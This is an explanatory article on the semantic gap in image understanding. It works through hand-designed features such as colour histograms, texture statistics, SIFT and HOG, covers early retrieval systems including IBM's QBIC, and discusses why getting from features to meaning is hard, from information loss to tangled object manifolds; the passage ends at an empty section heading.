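# Why Computers Struggle to Understand Images: The Gap Between Visual Features and Meaning

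## What is the semantic gap?

The semantic gap is the mismatch between what a computer can calculate from an image and what the image means to a person in a given situation. For example, a close-up of an orange and a photograph of the sun setting over the sea both show a glowing orange disc, so a program that compares colours will rate them as similar, even though someone looking for a picture of fruit would not want the sunset. Conversely, photographs of a red double-decker bus and a white racing bicycle have almost no colours in common and very different outlines, but both show vehicles, and either could illustrate an article about getting to work.

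To a computer, a digital colour photograph is a grid of tiny squares called pixels. Each pixel consists of three whole numbers, usually between 0 and 255, for the amounts of red, green and blue light at that spot. A photograph 1,000 pixels wide and 1,000 high therefore contains 3,000,000 numbers. If the photograph shows an orange on a table, none of these numbers marks where the orange ends and the table begins, or records that there is an orange.

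Comparing two such grids number by number doesn't reliably show whether the images have similar content. Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026) give two examples in *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a lecture for Stanford's computer vision course. When the camera moves, every pixel changes, even though the cat in front of it is the same. They also show a portrait of a woman beside three altered copies: one partly covered, one tinted, and one shifted sideways by a single pixel. All three copies are equally far from the original in pixel distance, although a person would barely notice the shift and would easily see the covering.

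Programs therefore usually work on features, which are measurements that condense many pixel values into a few numbers. Low-level features come straight from the pixels, such as how many of them are orange, how coarse a surface looks, or which way an edge runs. The fruit and the sunset really are alike in how many orange pixels they have, but that count doesn't measure what the person wanted to know.

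### The definition, clause by clause

The standard definition of the semantic gap comes from research on content-based image retrieval, which means searching a collection by computing on the images themselves instead of on captions or keywords. In *Content-Based Image Retrieval at the End of the Early Years*, Smeulders, Worring and colleagues (2000) define the gap as a "lack of coincidence" between what a program can get out of an image and the meaning that "the same data have for a user in a given situation". They reviewed some 200 works from the field and blamed most of the disappointment with early systems on a failure to recognise this gap.

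The size of the gap depends on the methods available for extracting information from images. In 2000, that information was mostly colour, texture and local shape. The phrase "the same data" means that the person and the program have the same picture, so whatever else the person has must come from somewhere other than the pixels. "Lack of coincidence" is a mild phrase that allows for features that match meaning some of the time. For example, a search for orange discs will find oranges, but also many sunsets.

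The last clause, about a user in a given situation, is the easiest to overlook. *Content-based Image Retrieval and the Semantic Gap in the Deep Learning Era* (Barz and Denzler, 2020) illustrates it with a painting by Georg Achen of a woman at a window in an old Danish castle, which different users can correctly interpret in different ways. An art historian may look for it by title. A magazine editor may want a picture of daydreaming or melancholy, and someone restoring a house may care only about the sunlit, old-fashioned room.

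The same holds when the user searches with an example image instead of words. Barz and Denzler give three different sets of correct results for one query photograph: edited copies of that photograph, other photographs of the same object, and photographs of the same kind of thing. A computer cannot determine from the query alone which set the user wants. Two people also often give the same object different names, so they may ask for the same thing differently. Bahmanyar et al. treat this mismatch as a further, "linguistic" semantic gap.

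### The sensory gap

Some of a program's errors occur because the camera didn't capture the necessary information, rather than because the program failed to understand meaning. Smeulders and colleagues call this the sensory gap, the mismatch between an object in the world and what a recording of it preserves.

A mug shows the difference between the sensory gap and the semantic gap. If its handle is turned away from the camera, the photograph could just as well show a beaker without a handle. The photograph lacks the information needed to tell them apart, so a person and a program would both have to guess or take another photograph. This missing information is the sensory gap. If the handle is visible, the sensory gap closes, at least for this question. Any person will then call the object a mug, but a program may have only a count of white pixels and some curved edges to go on, so the semantic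 gap is as wide as before.

The sensory gap also means that one object can produce different images. The same mug yields very different sets of numbers under a yellow lamp and under a grey sky, and neither set separates the colour of the mug from the colour of the light. Feature designers try to get round this with invariance, which means that a measurement stays the same when something irrelevant, such as lighting or position, changes.

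### Narrow and broad domains

The essay *The Holy Grail of Multimedia Information Retrieval* calls the word "gap" a major understatement, arguing that the meaning of an image has very little to do with the statistics of its pixel values. Its example is histogram equalisation, a routine operation that spreads an image's brightness values evenly over the available range. This changes the histogram counts that many retrieval systems relied on, but it rarely changes what people think the picture shows.

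This point is convincing for photographs in general, but less so for specialized collections, where simple measurements have worked well. Smeulders and colleagues explain why by distinguishing narrow domains from broad ones. A narrow domain is a collection of images with "limited and predictable variability in all relevant aspects of its appearance". In a broad domain, appearance varies without limit, even among images with the same meaning. Most collections fall somewhere between the two.

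Stamps are among the narrowest image domains. Every copy of a given stamp has the same design and inks, and lies flat under even light in the scanner. If the colours and their layout match in two scans, they almost certainly show the same stamp. A program can match stamps without any concept of postage because, when everything else is constant, a difference in the measured values nearly always corresponds to a difference the collector cares about.

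Frontal photographs of faces come close to this. In *View-Based and Modular Eigenspaces for Face Recognition*, Pentland, Moghaddam and Starner (1994) used only 20 numbers to describe each face in a collection of 7,562 photographs of about 3,000 people. Each number gave the strength of one standard pattern of light and dark, which the researchers had derived from a sample of 128 faces. When they picked 200 faces at random and looked for the most similar other face in the collection, it belonged to the same person 95% of the time.

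A second test widened the domain to photographs of 21 people, each taken from nine angles. For head positions between the angles in the training pictures, the two versions of the method recognised 90% and 88% of faces. For positions 45 degrees outside the training range, they recognised 50% and 43%. The people and the method were the same, so the drop was due to the angle of the head.

Photographs on the web vary widely. A bus may be red or yellow, near or far, seen from any angle, lit by street lamps, half hidden behind a tree, or painted on a mug. Smeulders and colleagues called internet images the broadest class then available. They pointed out that this class had no detailed models like those built for faces, because the number of things to model would be enormous. Even faces required a different approach when photographed outside the studio. *DeepFace* (Taigman et al., 2014) reached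 97.25% accuracy on a standard test of faces in unconstrained settings, using a program with more than 120 million adjustable numbers trained on four million labelled photographs.

The size of the semantic gap depends as much on the task as on the collection of images. According to Barz and Denzler, finding edited copies of a photograph involves almost no gap, since a program needs only a list of the permitted changes, such as cropping or rotation. Finding other photographs of the same building is harder, but a program can still do it by matching fine visual detail. Finding images of the same category involves the full semantic gap.

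Barz and Denzler tested whether progress in searching for images of buildings had carried over to more general photographs. They ran a series of successively better building-search methods on a collection of Flickr photographs with tags such as "lake", "sunset" and "portrait". Accuracy on buildings rose steadily from method to method, while accuracy on the general photographs slipped a little. They concluded that the gap had grown. That seems too strong, since the methods had been tuned for buildings, but the result does support the narrower claim that features can get better at telling landmarks apart without getting better at anything else.

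### A ladder of levels

*Mind the Gap* (Hare, Lewis and colleagues, 2006) puts a series of levels between the two sides of the gap, numbers and meaning, using a photograph of a wolf as an example. The top level combines the relations between objects with the fuller meaning of the scene. These are worth counting separately, because a program can get the relations right and still miss the meaning.

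| Level | What it holds | The wolf photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Pixel values | A grid of numbers |
| Features | Measurements on those values | Colour counts, patches of even colour, conspicuous spots |
| Objects | Groups of features that belong to one thing | Three separate regions |
| Labels | Names for the objects | "Wolf", "snow", "road" |
| Relations | How the objects stand to one another | The wolf is on the road, the snow beside it |
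| Full interpretation | The event, its setting and its significance | A wolf on a road in Yosemite National Park on a January day in 2004 |

A gap can open at each step. Computing features from raw data is plain arithmetic and always yields some result, but whatever the features leave out is missing from every level above. To get from features to objects, a program has to decide which patches belong together, and it may merge two similar things that are side by side. Labeling an object requires a choice of names, since the same object is both "a mountain" and "Mount Everest". A list of labels doesn't specify how the objects are related, so "wolf" and "road" fit both an animal trotting across the asphalt and one lying dead at the edge. Hare and colleagues observe that a system may also identify people and buildings correctly but give no indication that the scene is a demonstration involving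 police and students.

In a narrow domain with a narrow purpose, there is sometimes no semantic gap. Hare and colleagues mention a robot that identifies parts on a conveyor belt, where the name of the part is all the meaning anyone needs. By contrast, users of picture archives, in the experience of Hare and colleagues, very rarely ask for colours or textures. A typical request is for the racing driver Stirling Moss winning a particular trophy at Brands Hatch on 30 August 1968. These users start from the full meaning of an image, while most of the research that Hare and colleagues surveyed dealt with getting from features to labels.

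*Bridging the Gap between Semantics and Multimedia Processing*, by Moreno, Lima and colleagues (2019), uses this ladder and argues that the semantic gap consists of several gaps. It illustrates the upper part with Jacques-Louis David's painting *The Death of Marat*. Suppose a program has correctly labelled a knife, a wound, a letter and Marat himself. Because knives don't act on their own, it can be inferred that someone stabbed him. Recognizing the scene as a political murder also requires knowing that Marat was a radical leader in the French Revolution and that Charlotte Corday, whose signature is on the letter, was his declared enemy. Measuring the canvas more closely would not reveal Corday's politics. How much of an image's meaning depends on such cultural or personal knowledge is a large, separate question.

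Researchers still use the ladder, often with fewer levels. Mago, Mettes and Rudinac (2025) use three in *Looking Beyond the Obvious*, a survey of video understanding: shapes and edges at the bottom, objects, scenes and actions in the middle, and qualities such as mood, genre and artistic style at the top. They consider the bottom level almost trivial by now and see fast progress in the middle, but regard the top as the open problem. Their example is a system that recognises "crowd gathering" but not whether the crowd is protesting, celebrating or fleeing an emergency. Hare and colleagues used nearly the same example nineteen years earlier. The survey draws mainly on literature up to September 2024, so it is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

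### Networks, embeddings and models that answer in words

Most programs that interpret images are now neural networks, which turn an input into an output through layers of arithmetic with many adjustable numbers. Training on examples sets those numbers, so nobody has to write down what a cat looks like. MIT's *Representation Learning* explains that in a network trained to classify images, the early layers respond to edges and colours, the middle layers to textures and parts of objects, and the deepest layers to whole objects and scenes. These layers roughly match the lower half of the ladder, except that the network has learned its own features.

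An embedding is the list of numbers that a trained network uses to represent an image or a text, so that related items lie close together. Ontario Tech University's *CLIP* describes CLIP, a system in which one network for images and another for text learn to place their embeddings in a common space, so that a photograph of a bus lands near the words "a bus". Two vehicles can be close together in this space even if their colours are very different.

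A vision-language model takes images and text together and answers in text. A user can give it the photograph of the mug and ask what the object is for, or whether it can go in a dishwasher. *Intelligent Image Search Algorithms Fusing Visual Large Models* (2025) reports that models that learn from images and text together, such as CLIP, bridge the semantic gap but have difficulty with subtle visual detail.

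Recent tests have found problems at both the level of visual detail and the level of abstract meaning. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports that vision-language models use visual information much better when they can name it. *More Than Meets the Eye* (2026) reports that models still partly confuse the objects in a picture with a figurative meaning, so that a visible eye counts in favour of "eye candy".

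## What do colour, texture and shape features record, and what do they lose?

Before programs learned features from examples, researchers designed them by hand and had to choose what information each feature would discard. For example, if a feature ignores where an object is in the frame, a program can still match two photographs in which the object has moved, but it can't tell apart two pictures that differ only in how their parts are arranged.

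### Colour histograms

A colour histogram counts how many pixels of an image have each colour. A pixel can have any of about 16.8 million colours, so the program first groups similar colours into a limited number of bins. Smeulders and colleagues credit the idea of searching with histograms to Swain and Ballard's *Color Indexing* (1991). Swain and Ballard wanted a robot to recognise familiar objects quickly.

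Swain and Ballard compared two histograms by a method called histogram intersection. For each bin, the program takes the smaller of the two counts. It adds these up and divides by the number of pixels in the stored picture:

match = Σ min(Iⱼ, Mⱼ) / Σ Mⱼ

Here Iⱼ is the number of pixels in bin j of the new image, and Mⱼ is the number in bin j of the stored image. A match of 1 means every pixel in the stored image has a counterpart of the same colour in the new image, and a match of 0 means none does.

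Suppose there are only three bins, and the histograms record shares of the image instead of pixel counts:

| Picture | Blue | Tan | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beach at noon | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Desert under a clear sky | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| The same beach at dusk | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 |

The noon beach and the desert have an intersection of 0.45 + 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.90. The two pictures of the beach have an intersection of 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.25. A search for pictures like the noon beach would therefore rank the desert far above the other picture of the beach.

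The desert scores too high because the histogram counts all blue together, whether it is sea or sky. The dusk picture scores too low because the light has changed, an example of the sensory gap. Correcting for the colour of the light could bring the two beach pictures closer, but it wouldn't separate the beach from the desert.

A histogram also doesn't record where the colours are. Randomly shuffling the pixels of the beach photograph turns it into coloured static, but every bin keeps the same count, so the shuffled image still matches the original with a perfect score of 1. Later designs recorded some of the layout. The correlogram, for example, counts how often each pair of colours occurs at each distance apart.

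In their main test, Swain and Ballard matched 32 new photographs against 66 stored objects, such as cereal boxes, soup cans and shirts. The correct object came first in 29 cases and second in the other three. In one of those three, a can of chicken and rice soup ranked above the correct box of Raisin Bran. With only four ninths of each photograph left, the correct object still came first in 22 cases and was never lower than third.

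Dimming the light reduced accuracy much more. When Swain and Ballard cut every pixel value by 60%, the correct object ranked above only 62% of the others on average, compared with 50% for guessing. They could remove this weakness by dividing each pixel's red, green and blue values by their sum, so that only the proportions of the three counted. The average was then 98%, slightly below the original method's 99.9% under constant light. Some loss is to be expected because black, grey and white all have the same proportions. Invariance generally makes objects harder to distinguish, and Smeulders and colleagues point out that a measurement that ignores too many changes can no longer tell them apart.

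These results are for particular objects, not for kinds of object. Swain and Ballard note that it may not help a robot to assume that coffee cups are red and white, but if its owner's cup is, those colours are very useful for finding it. Even particular pictures become harder to tell apart by their histograms as a collection grows. Smeulders and colleagues cite experiments in which a histogram with 64 bins could distinguish at most about 25,000 images.

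### Texture statistics

Texture is the fine, repeated pattern of a surface, such as grass, brick or woven cloth. A histogram cannot capture it, because texture depends on which pixels are next to each other. In 1973, Haralick, Dinstein and Shanmugam published a way of counting neighbouring pixels, now called the grey-level co-occurrence matrix, which researchers still use.

The program first picks a step, such as one pixel to the right. It then goes through all pairs of pixels that are one step apart and fills in a table. The entry P(i, j) is the share of pairs in which the first pixel has grey level i and the second has grey level j. Finally, it condenses the table into a few features. One of them is contrast, which is large when neighbours differ a lot:

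contrast = Σ (i − j)² · P(i, j)

Take three patterns of four by four pixels, in which 0 is black and 1 is white. Each has eight black and eight white pixels, so their histograms are identical, but their contrasts differ:

| Pattern | Rows | Contrast, one step right | Contrast, one step down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright stripes | 0101 in every row | 1 | 0 |
| Chessboard | 0101 and 1010 in turn | 1 | 1 |
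| Two halves | 0011 in every row | 0.33 | 0 |

Haralick and colleagues tried such features on microscope photographs, aerial photographs and satellite images. On images kept out of training, the program chose the right category 89%, 82% and 83% of the time, respectively. All three are fairly narrow domains. Aerial photographs, for instance, are taken from a roughly known height, so a one-pixel step covers about the same distance on the ground in every picture. In holiday photographs, a brick wall can be two metres away or fifty, so a one-pixel step might stay within a brick or cross several.

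Haralick and colleagues defined 14 features of this kind. According to *Scaling laws for Haralick texture features of linear gradients*, the method is still widely used, although critics have found many of the 14 redundant.

Another way to measure texture is with oriented filters. A filter is a small grid of weights. The program lays it over each part of the image in turn, multiplies each pixel by the weight on top of it, and adds up the results. In a Gabor filter, the weights form stripes that fade towards the edge of the grid:

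g(x, y) = exp(−(x² + y²) / 2s²) · cos(2πx / w)

The number s sets the size of the filter, and w sets the width of one light and one dark stripe together. Rotating the grid gives the other directions. The response is strong where the image has stripes of about the same width and direction as the filter's. Programs commonly use four widths in six directions, which makes 24 filters. For each filter, the program keeps the average strength of the response over a region and how much it varies, so 48 numbers describe the region's texture.

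Averaging over the region discards the position of each stripe. This is useful for recognising cloth, because two pieces cut from the same roll should match, but a zebra's flank and a striped deckchair can also produce similar numbers. The measurements are also hard to put into words. A contrast of 0.33, for example, has no everyday name. Smeulders and colleagues add that most texture measurements correspond poorly to words, so they are of little use to someone who wants to describe a picture verbally.

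### Gradients and local shape

The features known as SIFT and HOG describe local shape by the directions in which brightness changes. At any pixel, this change has a strength and a direction, which together make up the gradient. Lowe (2004), in *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints*, calculates both from the four nearest neighbours. The horizontal change, dx, is the difference between the pixels to the right and left, and the vertical change, dy, is the difference between those above and below:

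strength = √(dx² + dy²)

direction = arctan(dy / dx)

If the pixel value changes by 3 horizontally and 4 vertically, the gradient's strength is √(9 + 16) = 5 and its direction is arctan(4/3), or about 53 degrees. Adding 20 to every pixel value leaves both changes the same. Doubling every value increases them to 6 and 8 and the strength to 10, but the direction is still about 53 degrees. This is why many lighting changes that would greatly alter a colour histogram have little effect on gradient directions.

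SIFT (Scale Invariant Feature Transform) applies this calculation around selected points. To find them, the program makes a series of increasingly blurred copies of the image and subtracts each copy from the next. It then looks for spots that stand out from all their neighbours, both in the same subtracted image and in those with slightly more or less blur. It drops spots with low contrast and spots on a straight edge, where the exact position along the edge is uncertain. An image of 500 by 500 pixels typically yields about 2,000 points.

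Each point has a size, set by the degree of blur at which it stood out, and an orientation, which is the dominant gradient direction around it. The program measures everything else relative to these two, so the description stays much the same when the picture is larger or rotated. It samples the gradients on a 16 by 16 grid and divides the grid into 16 squares. In each square, it adds up the gradient strengths in eight ranges of direction. This gives 16 × 8 = 128 numbers, which the program scales to a fixed overall length to cancel the effect of the doubling in the example above.

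The 128 numbers in a SIFT descriptor don't include colour, overall brightness or the exact position of an edge within its square. Lowe gave up exact position on purpose, because edges shift when the camera moves. He cites experiments in which Edelman, Intrator and Poggio turned computer models of objects and animals by 20 degrees. Recognition was 35% accurate if gradients had to line up exactly, and 94% if they could shift a little. SIFT has little to measure on smooth surfaces, so a plain white mug will produce far fewer points than a cereal box.

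To recognise an object, Lowe's program looks up the nearest stored match for each point. Many of these matches are wrong, so the program accepts an object only if at least three points agree on its position, size and orientation. In a test with 40,000 stored points, the program still correctly matched more than half of the points on a flat surface when the surface was tilted by 50 degrees. The usable range of angles is considerably smaller for solid objects.

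HOG (histograms of oriented gradients) uses similar counts but arranges them on a regular grid that covers a whole window, such as one the size of a standing person. In each grid cell, the program adds up the strengths of the gradients in each range of directions, then adjusts the totals for local contrast. The grid preserves the rough layout, so the curve of a head is still recorded above the slope of the shoulders.

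*Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* (2005) reports that these features clearly outperformed earlier ones at finding people. They separated people from background almost perfectly on an existing set of pedestrian photographs, so the researchers built a harder set with more than 1,800 images of people. This is progress towards meaning because "person" is a category, whereas Swain and Ballard's cereal boxes were individual objects. It helps that people who are standing or walking have roughly the same outline. Someone curled up on a sofa would produce quite different features.

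### The bag of visual words

Lowe's check on position works when the object is the same one each time. For a category such as bicycles, it is too strict, because a racing bicycle and a child's bicycle have similar parts in different proportions. The bag of visual words avoids the problem by ignoring position altogether. It has four steps:

1. **Detect:** Find a large number of small patches in each image, for example at SIFT points.
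2. **Describe:** Turn each patch into a list of numbers, such as the 128 numbers of SIFT.
3. **Cluster:** Collect the lists from many training images and sort them into, say, 1,000 groups of similar patches. The average of each group is a "visual word". One might correspond to a spoke meeting a rim, another to a dark corner.
4. **Count:** For a new image, assign each patch to the nearest visual word and count how often each word occurs.

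The result is again a histogram, but it counts visual words instead of colours. It reduces the description of an image with 2,000 patches from 256,000 numbers to 1,000 counts. Programs can compare these counts by histogram intersection, or learn from labelled examples which counts are typical of bicycles.

Patch counts contain more information about objects than colours do, because a patch with spokes is better evidence of a bicycle than a grey pixel. But they don't record how the patches are arranged. If a photograph of a bicycle is cut into large squares and shuffled, the counts stay nearly the same because only the patches along the cuts change, even though the wheels may now be above the saddle or in pieces. For the same reason, the counts can't distinguish a man carrying a bicycle from a man riding one unless some of the patches look different.

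### Why not cut out the objects first?

Many of these errors come from mixing the object with its surroundings. It therefore seems sensible to divide the image into objects first, a step called segmentation, and then measure the colour, texture and shape of each one. If segmentation worked, the sea and the sky would be separate regions, and the program could measure the outline of a bicycle without the wall behind it.

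The boundaries of objects often don't match the boundaries of colours or textures. If a woman in a red jumper and blue jeans stands in front of a red brick wall, the sharpest change of colour is at her waist, while the edge between jumper and wall is faint. A program that groups similar pixels may therefore group her jumper with the wall instead of with her jeans. People avoid this mistake because they recognise a woman and expect her clothes to belong together. The program would also have to recognise her before it could separate her from the wall, even though that separation was supposed to make recognition possible.

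Swain and Ballard concluded from earlier research that complete and reliable segmentation "cannot be done prior to recognition". This was one reason they chose histogram intersection, in which extra background pixels never lower the score. Nine years later, Smeulders and colleagues still considered automatic segmentation hard, if not impossible, for general photographs. They distinguished strong segmentation, where a region exactly matches the silhouette of one object, from weak segmentation, where a region is a uniform patch that ideally lies inside one object. Most search systems used weak segmentation or cut every image into fixed tiles.

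Strong segmentation was feasible in some narrow domains, where the photographer had already isolated the object. For example, a museum object on a plain background is easy to separate from it, especially if the program can assume that the object is near the centre.

### IBM's QBIC

QBIC (Query by Image Content), a system from IBM's Almaden Research Center, combined many of these measurements. To search, users could pick red from a colour wheel, choose a texture from a set of samples, or draw a shape. *The Query By Image Content (QBIC) System* (Ashley, Flickner and colleagues, 1995) gives the example of a search for images with a green background and a round red object in the upper left.

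The program calculated the features of every stored image in advance. When a user submitted a drawing as a query, it calculated the same features for the drawing and ranked the stored images by similarity. *Query by Image and Video Content* (Flickner, Sawhney and colleagues, 1995) demonstrates this on 12,968 pictures, using a drawing of a large magenta circle on green. Comparing full histograms of 256 colours was slow, so the program first made a rough comparison using three numbers per image. In a collection of 10,000 images, this left 1,000 for the full comparison.

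QBIC's designers wanted computers to measure images and people to interpret them. Flickner and colleagues explain that QBIC can find "fish-shaped objects" because shape is measurable, but they acknowledge that finding all the pictures of fish is much harder. A search based on a drawing of a trout returns things with a similar outline, so it may find a leaf but miss an eel. They also recall a conference where someone challenged the audience to write a program that could identify all the dogs in a children's book, as most three-year-olds can, but nobody accepted.

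QBIC needed human help with segmentation too. Someone had to mark a fox in the photograph to make it searchable as an object. The program sped this up, for example by pulling a roughly drawn line onto the nearest strong edge. Flickner and colleagues admit that doing all of it by hand was tedious.

### A detector built from skin colour and limbs

In 1996, Fleck, Forsyth and Bregler tested whether low-level features could answer a question about meaning if researchers added enough knowledge of the subject. Their program, described in *Finding Naked People*, had to decide without human help whether an image contained naked people.

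The system first used a filter to find skin. Human skin gets its colour from blood and from melanin, a yellow-brown pigment, so its hue stays within a limited range. More deeply coloured skin has more melanin, so the filter shifted the accepted range towards yellow for stronger colours. It also rejected areas with much texture, since skin is usually smooth. An image went on to the next stage only if likely skin covered at least 30% of it.

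The program then searched the skin areas for pairs of roughly parallel edges, which could be the two sides of a forearm or thigh. It treated each pair as a segment, joined segments into limbs, and combined limbs into larger groups such as a pair of hips or a spine with two thighs. Rules about anatomy excluded impossible combinations. For example, the two thighs had to be similar in width, and the trunk about twice as wide as either. If any of these groups remained, the program reported a naked person.

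Fleck and colleagues used 138 target images and 1,401 control images without naked people. They measured recall, the share of target images that the program found, and precision, the share of reported images that really were targets. A web page also titled *Finding Naked People* gives figures for a larger test. The table shows both, with the skin filter alone for comparison:

| Test | Stage | Targets reported | Controls reported | Recall | Precision |
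|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 138 targets, 1,401 controls | Skin filter alone | 119 | 104 | 86% | 53% |
| 138 targets, 1,401 controls | Skin and limbs | 72 | 48 | 52% | 60% |
| 565 targets, 4,289 controls | Skin filter alone | 448 | 485 | 79% | 48% |
| 565 targets, 4,289 controls | Skin and limbs | 241 | 182 | 43% | 57% |

In the 1996 test, the limb rules removed more than half of the false alarms, but they also lost 47 of the 119 targets that the skin filter had found. Precision rose by only seven percentage points. A revised version of the rules did better, with 74% precision and 44% recall on another set of images.

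The typical false alarms contained people, or skin-coloured materials such as wood, bread, animal skin and off-white walls, together with edges that looked like limbs. Industrial scenes caused trouble because they contain many parallel lines. The program tended to miss close-ups without arms or legs, side views with the arms hanging down, and people whose skin looked pale or washed out in the photograph. Most of the people in the target images were white, so the test provided weak evidence of how well the filter worked on other skin colours.

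Even some of the correct answers had little to do with nakedness. The controls included 58 pictures of clothed people, mostly showing their faces, and the skin filter rejected 50 of them. According to Fleck and colleagues, the main reason was that many of the faces took up too little of the picture. The filter could not detect clothes, and several close-up portraits passed it.

Precision also depends on how common the targets are. In the 1996 test, they made up 9% of all images. If only 1% of 10,000 images showed naked people, the program, with the same error rates, would find about 52 of the 100 targets and raise about 339 false alarms, so only 13% of its reports would be correct.

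Whether that is good enough depends on the purpose. Forsyth and Fleck (1999) argue that 50% recall is sufficient for a manager who wants to detect a steady flow of offensive images through an internet connection, since some of them will set off the alarm. If the program's errors were independent, the chance of missing ten such images in a row would be about one in a thousand. They consider low precision the greater problem, because false alarms confuse and annoy users.

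### What these features do well

Hand-designed features do best at the two easier search tasks described earlier, finding copies of a picture and finding other photographs of the same building. Shrinking a photograph hardly changes the share of each colour, so its histogram will usually still match the original's. Mirroring it doesn't change the histogram at all. A tint would change the histogram too much for a match, but it mostly preserves the gradient directions that SIFT records. SIFT also works on cropped photographs, because the points in the remaining part still match.

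Trademarks suit these methods for much the same reasons as stamps. Smeulders and colleagues mention a comparison of many shape features on 500 trademarks. They also class trademarks, traffic lights and printed letters as signs, which have one generally accepted meaning. Hardly any semantic gap remains once a program has matched a sign's shape.

Photographs of the same building differ more, since the camera may be closer, further to one side or partly behind a tree. SIFT can handle much of this variation, because window frames and carvings provide many distinctive points, and a few dozen matches in a consistent arrangement are very unlikely to arise by chance. However, strong sunlight from another side can change the gradients on carved stone, and matching will fail if the viewpoints are too far apart. SIFT also doesn't help find other buildings of the same kind. Given a photograph of one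 Gothic church, it will find more pictures of that church but will probably miss the Gothic church in the next town.

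## Why is it hard to get from features to meaning?

When a SIFT search for one Gothic church misses the one in the next town, there are two possible causes, which are easy to confuse. The SIFT numbers may no longer contain what the two churches have in common, such as their pointed arches, or they may still contain it in a form that a simple matching rule can't use. The program needs other features in the first case, but in the second it may only need to do more with the features it has.

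### Information that the features have lost

Calculating features from an image can't add information about the scene. In information theory, this is the data processing inequality. If a camera turns a scene S into an image X, and a program calculates features F from X alone, then

I(S; F) ≤ I(S; X)

Here I(S; X) is how much knowing the image reduces uncertainty about the scene, on average. It is usually measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

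The discussion of texture used three black-and-white patterns: upright stripes, a chessboard and two halves. If all three are equally likely, seeing the image provides log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of information about which one it is. Their histograms are identical, so the histogram provides 0 bits, and no later calculation on it can add any. The contrast one step to the right provides about 0.92 bits, because it separates the two halves from the other patterns but has the same value for the stripes and the chessboard.

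The inequality holds for every method, including neural networks. A network's last layer contains no more information about the scene than the pixels did, and a one-word answer such as "cat" contains far less. Good processing helps by discarding irrelevant information and rearranging the rest.

A program can still use knowledge from outside the image. If it has learned from many colour photographs, it can guess that the lawn in a black-and-white picture is green. That guess comes from the earlier photographs, so it will be wrong if someone has painted this lawn blue.

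### One image, many scenes

Some information disappears before the program calculates anything, because a photograph is flat. In a simple camera, the size of an object's image depends on the object's size H, its distance Z and the distance f between lens and sensor:

image size = f · H / Z

A toy car 7 centimetres long, half a metre away, has a length-to-distance ratio (H/Z) of 0.14. A real car 4.2 metres long, 30 metres away, has the same ratio. If the focal length f is 50 millimetres, both cars are 7 millimetres long on the sensor. Any other combination of length and distance with this ratio would give the same result.

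Mathematicians call a problem ill-posed if it has no solution, has more than one, or has a solution that changes drastically when the data change slightly. Working out a scene from a photograph is ill-posed because many scenes can match the same photograph. Smeulders and colleagues point out that different solid objects can produce identical flat images, and that without further knowledge we can't rule out that they are the same object.

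That further knowledge consists of assumptions about what the world is usually like. Smeulders and colleagues list sources including the physics of reflected light, the geometry of depth, facts about categories (a teapot has a spout) and human customs. For example, utensils are sized to fit the hand, so a teaspoon beside the car would suggest that the car is a toy. Such assumptions fail when the world is unusual, for example if the spoon were a giant sculpture in a park.

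Ill-posedness, meaning that different objects can produce the same image, explains less of the semantic gap than one might expect. In *Untangling invariant object recognition* (2007), the neuroscientists DiCarlo and Cox argue that the information needed for everyday recognition is usually in the retinal image but "badly formatted". They accept that some images are ambiguous, for instance when something hides most of an object or when the object points straight at the viewer, and that only prior assumptions can settle such cases.

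### Information in the wrong form

The simplest example of badly formatted information is exclusive-or, a rule that gives "yes" when exactly one of two things is true. It is also the rule for finding an edge in an image of only two pixels, since there is an edge if one pixel is bright and the other dark:

| Left pixel | Right pixel | Edge? | Left × right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | 0 |
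| 0 | 1 | Yes | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | No | 1 |

The two pixels together determine whether there is an edge, but neither is any use alone. Knowing that the left pixel is bright, for example, doesn't change the probability of an edge.

A linear classifier, one of the simplest decision rules, can't use this information. It multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds the results and reports an edge if the total is above a threshold t. It gets the two middle rows right only if both weights are greater than t, which makes their sum greater than 2t. It gets the first row right only if t is zero or more, which makes 2t at least as large as t. The sum of the weights is therefore greater than t, so any weights that work for the first three rows make the classifier wrongly report an edge in the last row.

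The last column of the table solves the problem. The sum left + right − 2 × (left × right) is 0, 1, 1 and 0 in the four rows, so a threshold of one half gives the right answer every time. The program calculates the product from the two pixels, so the product only puts their information into a form that the classifier can use, without adding any.

### Tangled surfaces

DiCarlo and Cox describe the same difficulty for real objects. They treat an image as a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel, so a photograph of 120 by 120 pixels is a point in a space of 14,400 dimensions. If a face turns slightly, many pixels change slightly, and the point moves a little. All the images of the face as it turns left, right, up and down form a two-dimensional surface, which DiCarlo and Cox call the object's manifold. Changes in size, position and lighting add dimensions to the manifold.

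These surfaces are strongly curved. For example, suppose a white dot moves across a row of three black pixels, producing the images (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Halfway along the straight line between the first and last images is (0.5, 0, 0.5), which shows two grey dots instead of one white dot in the middle. The real path therefore bends away from the straight line.

To recognise a face, a linear classifier makes a flat cut through this space, with one person's images on one side and everyone else's on the other. DiCarlo and Cox generated images of two model faces with mild changes in pose, position, size and lighting, and found that the surfaces formed by the two sets of images were badly tangled. They compare the surfaces to two sheets of paper crumpled together. The sheets never cross, so every image belongs to only one person, but no flat cut separates them.

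Replacing the pixels with hand-designed features didn't solve this. DiCarlo and Cox passed the same images through 500 simulated cells based on Gabor filters, the striped filters used to measure texture, and the surfaces stayed tangled. They then simulated 500 cells that each responded most strongly to one of the faces, even when its pose, size and position changed somewhat. With these cells, a flat cut separated the surfaces. However, this second simulation only shows what a good representation would look like, because DiCarlo and Cox gave the cells these properties directly. They acknowledge that nobody yet knew how to calculate such responses from real images. They proposed that the brain's visual pathway untangles the surfaces gradually, in a series of steps.

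*Toward a Geometric Theory of Manifold Untangling* (2023) distinguishes two general strategies: embedding, which moves the surfaces into a space with more dimensions, and flattening, which straightens them locally. Adding the product column in the edge table is a small example of embedding, because it moves four points from a plane into three dimensions, where a flat cut can separate them.

Neither strategy can help at a point where two surfaces touch. The same image could come from either object, so the information needed to tell them apart has been lost. Features can also create new points like this, as the histogram does when it is the same for the stripes and the chessboard.

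### Ignoring changes without confusing objects

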